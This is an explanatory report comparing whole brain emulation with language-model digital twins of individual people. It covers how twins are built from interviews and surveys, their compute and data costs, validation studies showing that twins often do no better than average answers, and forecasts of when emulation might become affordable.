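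Nobody knows which of these is closer, and nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from those in a brain. But most of the rules are probably similar from person to person, so researchers might have to work them out only once and then adjust them for each person's genes.

Simulating the molecules instead is still very slow. In 2025, Bartol and colleagues reported a simulation of about 1,000 molecules in a single synapse. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 processor-hours, so simulating an hour would take more than 860,000.

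A September 2026 study described by Januszewski and Jain combined a wiring map with other measurements to explain how a small circuit in the elephantnose fish's brain learns. The circuit predicts what the fish's senses will detect. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. A circuit with such a specific job is easier to explain than human memory.

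Small errors in the rules could build up. Suppose a synapse should keep its strength, but the emulation's rule weakens it by 0.1% an hour. A one-hour laboratory test would probably miss the error, but after 30 days the synapse would have lost just over half its strength.

### Hormones and the body

Synapses carry only some of the brain's signals. Neuropeptides carry others, and even the worm C. elegans, with its 300 neurons, has genes for more than 300 of them. Researchers have identified 461 pairs of peptides and matching receptors. Some peptides take effect within seconds and others over hours. A wiring map shows neither these signals nor their timing.

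A person's brain also responds to the rest of the body. When someone is frightened, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and cortisol, the heart speeds up, and the brain reacts to both changes. Hunger, tiredness and illness affect mood in similar ways. An emulation would need a virtual body that produces these signals and responds to the brain.

A brain scan can't show how strongly the person's adrenal glands responded to stress. Somebody would have to measure that while the person was alive, or else use an average, which might make the emulation of an anxious person calm.

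Linssen and Koene go further and expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift when someone leaves a biological body, even if the brain copy is good. Nobody has done this, so their prediction has no direct evidence.

### How much error a personality can survive

Drugs provide the best reason to think that small chemical errors matter. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, and can do so within an hour without rewiring the brain. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be like the same person permanently on a drug.

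Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. Studies have linked a common variant of this gene to better working memory. If an emulation used the wrong variant, the copied person might find it easier or harder to keep several things in mind at once.

Any one gene usually has a small effect, though. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, and each accounts for only a tiny part of the differences between people. A single error of that size might go unnoticed, but an emulation could have hundreds of them, and an error in a general rule affects every synapse that follows it. These errors might partly cancel out, but they would add up if they were in the same direction.

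The main reply is that people remain the same person through much larger changes. Some lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery and can still think and speak. Others take antidepressants for years, go through puberty or become paralysed from the neck down. Their families don't usually conclude that somebody else has taken their place. If identity can survive these changes, it should also survive a slightly inaccurate dopamine system.

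This is a good argument against demanding a perfect copy, but being the same person is different from having the same personality. A brain injury can leave someone with the same name, memories and family but a much shorter temper, and relatives sometimes say that the person they knew has gone. An emulation could likewise count as the same person without reproducing the temperament its makers wanted to copy.

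The human examples also leave most of the biology working. A paralysed person's blood still carries hormones to the brain, and an injured brain still learns by its old rules. An emulation might get all of those rules slightly wrong at once, which no injury or drug does. Researchers could test this first in a mouse by training it, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation remembers the training and keeps learning as other mice do. Nobody can run that test yet, because there is no complete map of a mouse brain.

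## Building a model of a person from their words and answers

A digital twin can be built from a person's words and answers, without a brain scan. Its builder has to decide what information to collect about the person, how to give it to the language model, and how to correct the model's mistakes.

### What to collect

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It worked through 99 scripted questions, starting with the person's life story, and asked an average of 82 follow-up questions. Each participant spoke about 6,500 words.

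Questionnaires have direct questions about attitudes and personality, and the answers are easy to compare between people. In Park and colleagues' tests, twins built from questionnaires did better on attitudes than twins built from interviews, which did better on questions about work, religion and social class. Twins built from both did better than twins built from either alone.

Private messages show how a person writes to friends, which published work often doesn't, and diaries supply memories. Recording everything a person says would capture much more, but Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, point out that many of the most important events happened before the recording began or only in the person's head. They still recommend recording conversations because transcription software keeps improving.

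A twin doesn't need all of this to answer survey questions. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on a general survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, starting with the questions whose answers varied most. The first three quarters of the questions gave most of the benefit, and the last quarter added a little more accuracy at a much higher cost.

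The topic of the data matters too. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, predicted people's answers to a test of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The most relevant parts of a person's data worked nearly as well as all of it, and much better than age, sex and other demographic facts. A builder who doesn't know what people will ask the digital twin therefore has to collect information on many subjects.

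### Prompt, retrieval or fine-tuning

The simplest way to use the data is to put it in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, with an instruction to reply as this person would. The model can then take every fact into account. But a prompt has a maximum length, often about a million tokens, and the model has to process all of it.

With retrieval, the builder keeps the data in a separate archive. Software searches it for passages related to each question and adds only those to the prompt. The archive can be any size, but the model can't use passages the search misses. If someone asks the twin whether it would lend money to its brother, the search might find a diary entry about debt and miss one about a fight between the brothers at school.

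Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's data, which changes the model's parameters. This removes the limit on the data's length, but it is hard to check what the model has learned, and correcting it requires more training. Turchin and Sitelew prefer prompts for these reasons, and because a text file will also work with later models.

The results of fine-tuning depend on what the model trains on. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.6% accuracy from a small OpenAI model fine-tuned on 500 training samples, and 71.7% from putting each person's answers in the prompt. Park and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, from 69.0% to 75.2% by fine-tuning it, but they used other participants' interviews and those participants' answers to the same questions as in the test. The model learned how an interview relates to survey answers in general.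 Neither experiment shows what a model would learn from decades of one person's speech.

Builders can also shorten the data, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that a person's raw answers worked better than a written summary with all three models they tried. In Park and colleagues' study, replacing the interview with bullet points lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so for multiple-choice questions, most of the useful information was in the facts and opinions rather than the person's way of speaking. A twin that has to sound like someone also needs examples of how they talk.

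*guardian angel*, an essay about personal AI assistants, argues that prompting a model with fixed parameters will never be good enough, and proposes continually training the model on its user.

### Turchin's sideloading

Alexey Turchin, who writes about digital immortality, calls his method sideloading. The word comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die makes a model of himself to help raise his son, and keeps adjusting it until it behaves as he does. Sideloading differs from earlier plans to reconstruct people from the records they leave mainly because the living person corrects the model.

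Turchin and Sitelew's paper and *OpenSideloading*, a guide updated in November 2025, describe roughly these steps:

1. Write down at least 100 core facts about yourself, starting with those that best predict your behaviour. Your age and native language belong near the top, and the name of an old teacher near the bottom.
2. Put diaries and other memories in a separate file that the model can search.
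3. Add chat logs as examples of your style.
4. Add general instructions that tell the model to reason from the facts and to describe the person's thoughts and actions as well as their speech.
5. Ask the model questions, correct it and repeat.

If the model gets a fact wrong, the person adds the right one to the file, and if the tone is wrong, they add a rule such as "be less rude". Turchin's model sometimes went back to talking like an ordinary AI assistant or recited his file like a search engine. It also sometimes made him more vulgar than he is, probably because of stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. The person correcting the model is also a source of error, because people get tired after reading many answers and may begin to imitate the chatbot.

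After about a month of work, Turchin estimated that his model got 70% of facts right and captured 20% of his style and personality. It produced almost no original ideas worth having. He also estimated that his files held about a tenth of the memories he could write down if he had unlimited time.

Turchin and Sitelew nevertheless call sideloading the only technology for immortality that works. It works in the sense that anyone can build such a model today and keep the files indefinitely. But the percentages are Turchin's own estimates about a copy of himself, and he showed samples to only two friends. He didn't measure how consistently he would answer the same questions, or how well a model given only his age, sex and nationality would do. *OpenSideloading* repeats the claim about immortality but gives sideloading a low score on whether the copy would be the same person.

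Turchin's *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes a later project, a model of a Russian transhumanist who died in 2022 and so could not correct it himself. The model uses 4,000 pages of messages, articles and other people's memories, or about three million tokens. Kiriluk's mother and friends talk to it and correct it. A close friend thought it reproduced his style, slang and interests very well. Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their religion or their views on consciousness.

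Unlike an emulation with fixed synapses, this model can also remember new events. The program saves every conversation. In an early version, someone told the model that one of Kiriluk's articles had come out. The model agreed, but in later conversations it still talked about finishing it, because the original file had not changed. The program now keeps a separate list of current facts, updates it after every conversation and reads it before anything else. Even so, the model often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD, so somebody has to correct it by hand every day.

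Saving new facts may not be enough to make a twin develop as the person would have. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes a person's memories from the way experience changes that person. For example, two people can remember the same divorce, and only one may stop trusting others. A twin with a good record of the divorce would still need some way to predict whether the person would stop trusting others.

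### How much computing a twin needs

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the compute they need depends on the number of active parameters. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write 10 tokens a second, as in the earlier example, which is faster than people normally talk. The moderately detailed brain emulation needs between 3 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, depending on how often it updates its synapses. That is 150,000 to 7 million times as much as the model needs.

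At one byte per parameter, 10^11 parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100s. A model with 10^12 parameters that uses a tenth of them at a time would need 13 H100s, compared with tens of thousands for the emulation.

A long prompt requires computation that the 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s figure doesn't include. Reading a million tokens takes at least 2 × 10^17 FLOP, as much as writing for 28 hours at 10 tokens a second. One H100 at 40% utilisation would need more than eight minutes to do this, which costs about 28 cents at $2 an hour. Turchin and Sitelew paid around $1 per answer with a prompt of this length in 2024, and *OpenSideloading* puts some later set-ups at about $10. An operator can avoid much of the repeated work by saving the model's processed version of the prompt. Kiriluk's model costs $110 to $120 a month to run, including images. One of Park and colleagues'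 interviews is perhaps 16,000 tokens including the questions, which an H100 can process in about eight seconds.

Fine-tuning on a lifetime of speech would take more. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 60 years says about 350 million words, or roughly 5 × 10^8 tokens. That would fill a million-token prompt 500 times over, so the builder would have to use retrieval or fine-tuning. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

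6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^8 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

One H100 would need about 210 hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $420. But a single chip doesn't have enough memory to train a model this large. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the builder might use 20 chips for about 10 hours. Training only a small set of extra parameters, as Park and colleagues did, needs less memory.

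Even the less compute-intensive emulation would use 3 × 10^20 FLOP in about 17 minutes. Training such a model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes 20,000 times as much compute as adapting it to one person, but another developer has already done that training.

### How much information speech contains

At about six bytes a word, 350 million words come to 2.1 gigabytes. A record of one brain's wiring would take about 2 petabytes, roughly a million times as much.

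| | Digital twin | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Running speed | 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^17 to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 0.1 to 1 terabyte | 2,700 to 5,400 terabytes |
| Data from the person | 2.1 gigabytes, for a lifetime of speech | 2 petabytes, for the wiring alone |

The difference may be larger, because people repeat themselves. Turchin and Sitelew compressed the collected works of several writers to see how much of the text was new. Lenin's works are ten times as long as Shakespeare's but only about seven times as large after compression. If a lifetime of speech compressed as much as Lenin's works, it would shrink to about 330 megabytes. Everyday talk is probably more repetitive than published writing, so the figure could be lower. The wiring data might also compress, but nobody knows by how much.

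On the other hand, a twin doesn't have to get everything from the person's data, because the language model's training already covers a lot of what people have in common. Turchin and Sitelew guess from the longest memoirs that everything a person remembers and could put into words would fill about 10,000 pages, or 10 megabytes. If that is right, a lifetime of speech is more than long enough to contain a person's memories. But, as with the diary, recording more doesn't recover memories that the person never mentions.

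### Normalised accuracy

People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers can't expect a twin to match every answer. They ask participants the same questions again some weeks later, then calculate normalised accuracy by dividing the twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency.

Suppose Ana answers ten yes-or-no questions, and two weeks later she gives the same answer to eight of them. Her digital twin matches seven of her original answers. Its raw accuracy is 70%, and its normalised accuracy is 7 ÷ 8, or 87.5%.

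The twin may score this high without having captured most of what makes Ana different from other people. If a program that always gives the most popular answer matches six of her answers, its normalised accuracy is 75%, and the twin's information about Ana has added only one correct answer. The score also depends on how consistent Ana is. If she had repeated only seven answers, the same twin would have scored 100%.

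A normalised score therefore needs a baseline. The most useful one is a twin built only from the person's demographics, such as age, sex, race and political party, because the comparison shows how much the interview or questionnaire added.

### Testing twins of 1,052 people

Participants in Park and colleagues' study took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-question Big Five personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Park and colleagues put each person's data into a prompt for a language model and compared the model's answers with the person's first set.

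They took care not to give the answers away. They removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and hid the questions they were testing from the twins. For the Big Five, they hid every question about the trait that the twin had to predict. These are the results in the November 2026 version of the paper, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5:

| Test | Demographics only | Interview and survey | The person two weeks later |
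|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, accuracy | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| The same, normalised | 76% | 92% | 100% |
| Big Five, correlation | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Big Five, average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The normalised row divides the average accuracies by 79.5%. Twins built from the interview alone score 87% by this measure. The often-quoted 85% comes from the first version of the study, which used an older model.

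Always choosing the most common survey answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so demographics added only about one percentage point. The interview and survey together added another 12.4 points, or 65% of the gap between the demographics-only twins and the people's own consistency. This is good evidence that the twins learned something about individuals.

Park and colleagues also asked the model to answer without any information about the person. Twins built only from demographics agreed with these generic answers 75% of the time and with the real person 61%. Twins built from the interview and survey agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with the real person 73%.

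The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions studying full time, the model can infer that they probably don't have a boss.

Demographics-only twins had an average error of 0.65 on the Big Five, no better than giving everyone the sample's average scores, even though their correlations look high. The interview and survey reduced the error to 0.47, about halfway to the participants' own 0.30.

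Personal information didn't help in the economic games. In one, a player receives money and decides how much to share with a stranger. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and no prompt-based twin did clearly better. The twins tended to choose what would earn them the most money, while people were less calculating. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is involved. They propose adding records of what people do.

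The twins also exaggerated the effects in the psychology experiments, typically by a factor of 8.2 when given only demographics and 4.9 when given the interview and survey.

Three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before that, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Five hundred questions for 2,058 people

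Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset for building and testing digital twins. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the journal version. The researchers surveyed Americans online in four waves in early 2025, and 2,058 completed all four. The first three waves contained 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and purchases. The fourth repeated 88 of them at least two weeks later. Participants spent about 2.4 hours in total and earned $37.

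The 88 repeated questions came from 16 classic experiments on human judgement and a study of which products people would buy at different prices. Toubia and colleagues built the twins from the answers to the other questions and had them predict the answers to these 88.

Near misses earned partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step in a range of six, so it scores 83%. The digital twins averaged 71.7% and the people's own consistency was 81.7%. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%. But with partial credit, random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% when normalised, so the twins covered a little over half of the distance between random guessing and the people's own consistency.

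Some of the errors came from what the language model already knew. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54, compared with about 10% of the people. Another question was whether to take a vaccine that had a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did. A twin has to reproduce a person's ignorance and odd choices as well as their opinions, and 500 answers weren't enough for the model to do that reliably.

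Newer models haven't solved the problem. Zhang and Ma ran the same test with several later ones and got between 67.8% and 72.0%.

Toubia and colleagues didn't report a demographics-only baseline. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, includes one for the same panel, though with different questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that, across 164 outcomes, twins given all of a person's data averaged 74.8% accuracy and twins given only 14 demographic facts averaged 74.6%. A model given no information about the person reached 73.4%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from predicting how people in general answer.

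Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from personal data, perhaps partly because their interviews and surveys covered subjects close to the General Social Survey's. Zhang and Ma's result on the Big Five is consistent with this explanation, since relevant answers helped far more than demographics. After a long conversation about someone's life, a twin may therefore predict their views on religion well, but predict their product choices or judgments of risk no better than a stereotype would.

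## Checking whether the model behaves like that person

A digital twin can get most of a person's answers right without capturing anything particular to that person, because people agree about a great deal and the average answer is often close. To show that the twin has reproduced someone's personality, its makers have to demonstrate that it predicts that person's answers better than the average answer does.

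Researchers rarely check whether a model behaves like the person it is meant to emulate. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 studies that used language models in place of people. Only six compared the model's predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of them used the average answer as a baseline.

### How the average can beat a twin

Suppose five people rate how much they enjoy parties on a scale from 1 to 7, and two companies each build a twin of every person. The numbers are invented.

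| Person | Real answer | Average answer | Company A's twin | Company B's twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Erin | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Farid | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Accuracy, with credit for near misses | | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Correlation with the real answers | | none | 0 | 0.97 |

Guessing 4 for everybody gives the highest accuracy, although it gives Ben and Farid the same score. Company A's twins are more accurate than Company B's, but their answers are unrelated to who likes parties. Company B's twins all like parties too much, yet they put the five people in almost the right order. Subtracting 1.6 from each of their answers would raise their accuracy to 92%. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not get Company A's twins above 80%.

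The correlation has to be calculated across people, one question at a time. A correlation across one person's answers to many questions can be high for the same reason that accuracy can. Almost everyone agrees that family matters and disagrees that stealing is fine, so the average answers correlate with nearly anyone's. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for digital twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants, using six language models. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Those across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were in the range that random answers would produce.

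### Twins compared with the average

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the same panel, on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. Each person's digital twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with their 500 or so earlier answers in the prompt.

The twins were about 75% accurate, almost the same as twins given only demographic facts. Random answers were 63% accurate. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographics-only twins. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people.

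The personal data hardly moved the model from its default answers. On average, a twin's answer differed from the real person's by 25% of the scale, from the model's answer with no personal information by 18%, and from the answer of a twin given only demographics by 13%. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Ahn and colleagues then compared twins with the average answer in four public datasets. They calculated the average from the other participants' answers, so each person's own answer could not affect it.

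| Dataset | Model | Twin's accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | Individual differences explained by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate in every dataset. For the last column, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average from both the person's answer and the twin's, then measured how closely the remainders matched. The match was weak but real, since swapping predictions between participants in the first dataset reduced the 4.4% to less than 0.04%.

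The average has one advantage in this comparison, because it uses other people's answers to the same question. A twin can answer a question nobody has asked, so it may be useful even when it is slightly less accurate. But the average contains nothing specific to the individual, so if a twin is no more accurate than the average, there is little reason to think it has captured a personality.

People's own inconsistency doesn't explain the poor results. When the Twin-2K-500 participants answered the same questions again, 61% of the variation around the average persisted. The digital twins explained only 5.3% of the variation, which is just under 9% of the part that persisted.

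Nearly all of the stable variation came from people's reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, rather than from a general habit of giving high or low answers. The twins captured about 10% of these reactions, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%.

This also explains why the same panel's twins looked good at first. Ahn and colleagues calculate that the twins have a normalised accuracy of 89%, compared with 93% for the average answer.

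### Whether richer data or newer models help

Kinzinger and Hartmann found the most encouraging correlations when they tested their twins of 500 Germans on 183 held-out questions with three open models. In the best case, the correlation across people rose from 0.30 with demographic facts to 0.59 with all the data. The higher correlation accounts for about 35% of the differences between people. The extra data helped most on questions where the model's default answer was usually wrong, raising accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of questions and 2.2 points on the easiest third.

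Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German survey contains more distinguishing information than Twin-2K-500. The choice of test questions probably also matters. Kinzinger and Hartmann held out random questions from a single survey, and many were about jobs, migration and housing, where one answer often limits another. For example, someone who says they are retired is unlikely to report a long commute. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, where the earlier answers gave fewer clues.

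The same explanation may apply to Park and colleagues' better results. It also fits Ahn and colleagues' finding from Twin-2K-500 that the twins captured far more of people's particular reactions on ten questions about government policy than on 29 others, although people's views were about equally stable on both sets.

But missing data can't be the whole problem. Ahn and colleagues fitted ridge regression, an ordinary statistical method, to the same personal records and other participants' answers to the test questions. It explained 9.0% of individual differences in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The records therefore held useful information that the twins' answers didn't reflect, though the regression had the advantage of other people's answers.

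Newer models have made little difference so far. Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 on its least random setting, which reached a correlation of 0.23. Zhang and Ma checked whether twins reproduced 16 reasoning effects seen in the human participants, such as sensitivity to how a choice is worded. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of them, but it was no more accurate than the other five models, which reproduced 5 to 7.

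Fine-tuning can make twins' answers look more human without making each twin more like the person it represents. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers, the spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the twins captured less than half as much of each person's particular reactions as before. In the social science dataset, another fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of individual differences on the studies used to train it and only 0.7% on new ones.

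### People far from the average

A model that drifts towards the average does worst on people with unusual traits, and those traits are often what friends would recognise first. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 Facebook users. They gave each user's posts, typically about 870 words, to GPT-4 and three small open models, and had each model fill in a 60-question Big Five test as that user. They compared the results with baselines including random draws from the general population's scores and the same models' answers without any posts.

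For openness, GPT-4's scores missed by an average of 0.50 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for the random draws. But the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Two of the small models missed by only 0.47 when given no posts. These users were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model could do well by describing everybody as open.

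Adding more of a user's posts sometimes reduced the error and sometimes increased it. In another test, Di Cursi and colleagues replaced the posts with each user's true Big Five scores. GPT-4 then matched even users with very high or low extraversion and neuroticism, while the small models still drifted towards the middle on some traits. Short Facebook posts are a weak source and these models are old, so the study is better evidence about how to test twins than about how good today's twins could be.

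Peng and colleagues found a related pattern using much richer data. Their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues' best twins had smaller accuracy gaps by education and income than twins built only from demographics. Those gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups answered.

### A protocol for testing a twin

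Someone with a twin of themselves or a relative could test it in seven steps.

1. Hold back questions before building the twin. The person should answer them twice, a few weeks apart, to show how consistent they are. Holding back whole subjects is a harder test than holding back random questions, because it removes the closely related answers. Researchers have tested twins this way more than any other.

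2. Compare the twin with the average and with other people. Suppose people rate camping 3 out of 7 on average and opera 4, while Rosa rates them 6 and 2. Her twin should be well above the average on camping and well below it on opera. It should also match Rosa better than it matches strangers of her age and background. If there are twins of many people, the tester can calculate the correlation across people on each question. The evidence so far ranges from about 0.2 on new subjects to 0.59 on familiar ones.

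3. Score the unusual answers separately. The tester should pick out the questions on which the person is furthest from the average before seeing the twin's answers. Otherwise, dozens of ordinary answers can hide a failure on the few that make the person distinctive.

4. Check behaviour as well as self-description. The twin could predict how much the person gave to charity last year or which invitations they accepted. The best evidence so far comes from Park and colleagues' economic games, played for real money, in which personal data didn't improve the predictions. None of the studies above compared twins with records of everyday behaviour.

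5. Write new situations. People tend to keep whatever option is already selected for them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. The model had probably learned the published result from its training text. A tester should therefore avoid well-known puzzles and personality tests, or at least add some unfamiliar ones.

6. Ask about memories that aren't in the data. A relative could list twenty events that the person remembers but the builder never recorded. The tester would then count how often the twin gives the right answer, admits that it has no record, or invents something. None of the studies above ran this test.

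7. Repeat everything after several months. The tester should keep the original twin unchanged and see whether it still matches the person, then do the same with a twin that has received new information. The person's own old answers make a good baseline, since a twin that predicts less well than they do hasn't followed the person's development.

Almost nobody has tested the last step, because most retests come only two to four weeks later. Zhang and Ma provide the closest evidence, using a survey repeated during the COVID-19 pandemic. They changed the date and news events in the twins' prompts, and for most models accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. The models usually identified the date they were given, but it had little effect on their answers. A twin can also change when the person hasn't, because the company that runs the underlying model may replace that model.

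A twin that passes on one subject may fail on another. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) treats a twin's ability to replace human answers in research surveys as something to establish separately for each quantity a researcher wants to measure.

### Tests for brain emulations

An emulation has to produce the right behaviour through the right internal activity, so researchers can test both. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for the activity, which Zanichelli and colleagues discuss, is to predict it to within the brain's own noise. A brain never responds exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect emulation wouldn't match a recording exactly, but the difference should be no larger than the brain's own variation. Similarly, a digital twin's accuracy can't be expected to exceed the person's own consistency.

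The best test of this kind on a whole brain uses the zebrafish larva whose activity and wiring researchers recorded. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the activity of 71,721 neurons over the next 30 seconds, given either the previous four seconds or the previous four minutes of activity. During the two-hour recording, the fish saw nine kinds of visual scene, one of which the researchers kept entirely for testing.

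The baselines work like the average answer in a survey. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average level, and the other uses the neuron's average response to the same scene. Most models beat the first baseline, but with only four seconds of context, fewer than half of the model runs beat the second when predicting 30 seconds ahead. Errors were often larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps the fish learn and form memories.

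Nobody can yet say how close these models are to the brain's own noise, because Lueckmann and colleagues don't know how large that noise is. Their microscope also captured only about one image a second, too slow to show single spikes. A good score wouldn't make a model an emulation. The first models tested learned patterns in the activity without using the wiring, so they imitate the brain's output much as a digital twin imitates a person's answers.

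Zanichelli and colleagues discuss the embodied Turing test, which a simulated animal passes if it behaves indistinguishably from a real one when given a body. They want researchers to combine tests of neural activity and behaviour with deliberate interference. For example, an experimenter could silence the same neurons in a fish and in its model and check whether both stop turning. A model that had only learned the usual patterns would probably fail, because it had not been trained on that situation.

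Giving plausible human answers is easier than giving Rosa's, just as behaving like a mouse is easier than behaving like one particular mouse. A human emulation would therefore also need the seven steps above. Because the scan destroys the brain, testers would have to collect the person's answers and do the retests while the person was alive. The memory step would separate the two kinds of copy most clearly. An accurate emulation should be able to describe an event that nobody had recorded, and someone else who was there could check the details.

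## Working out dates for each kind of personality emulation

A proven copy of someone needs affordable computing, data about that person, and tests that show whether the copy behaves as they do. A forecaster can date each of these separately:

1. Choose the target and the buyer. A twin that answers surveys needs much less than an emulation that keeps learning, and a research laboratory can pay far more per hour than a family.
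2. Find the compute date, when the cost of running the copy falls to what that buyer can pay.
3. Find the data date, when somebody could collect everything the copy needs.
4. Find the validation date, when the tests could finish. Testing can't start until there is a copy to test.
5. Take the latest date.

Estimating the date from three single best guesses gives a result that is too early. Suppose computing, data and tests each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, independently of one another. The chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5%. If the possible dates for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, the combined chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2058. It is better to give each date a range and combine the ranges.

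### When an emulation becomes affordable

Running a brain emulation on 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, compares this with a senior professional, who costs about $200 an hour. The emulation's cost would have to fall 200-fold to match. If it falls as fast as AI chips' performance per dollar rises, 1.49× a year, the wait is:

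ln(40,000 ÷ 200) ÷ ln(1.49) = 5.30 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 13 years

That gives a date of about 2040. Epoch AI adjusted the growth rate for inflation, so the $200 is in today's money. Its 90% range for the rate is 1.36× to 1.66× a year, which gives a date of 2044 at the low end and 2037 at the high end.

The starting cost is less certain than the growth rate. It depends on the level of biological detail, and each tenfold change in cost moves the date by almost six years. Anthropic's Claude helped write the memo and drafted most of the appendices, including the detailed hardware calculations.

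The growth rate may also be wrong for emulations, because it measures growth in arithmetic, and an emulation needs most of its chips for their memory. Wing's *The AI Memory Stack*, an investment firm's article, and Zanichelli and colleagues both put long-run growth in memory bandwidth at 1.6-fold every two years. The last column below uses this rate, equivalent to 1.26× a year.

| Detail needed | Cost per hour today | $200 an hour, at 1.49× a year | $200 an hour, at 1.26× a year |
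|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much | $4,000 | 2034 | 2039 |
| Central estimate | $40,000 | 2040 | 2049 |
| Ten times as much | $400,000 | 2046 | 2059 |

Bandwidth is only a proxy for the number of gigabytes a dollar buys, which is what matters here. That number hardly changed between the V100 and the H100, and if it stayed flat, the cost would never reach $200. Epoch AI reports that demand for high-bandwidth memory exceeded supply and that its price spiked in early 2026. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, this memory accounts for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in spending on chip components between 2024 and 2025.

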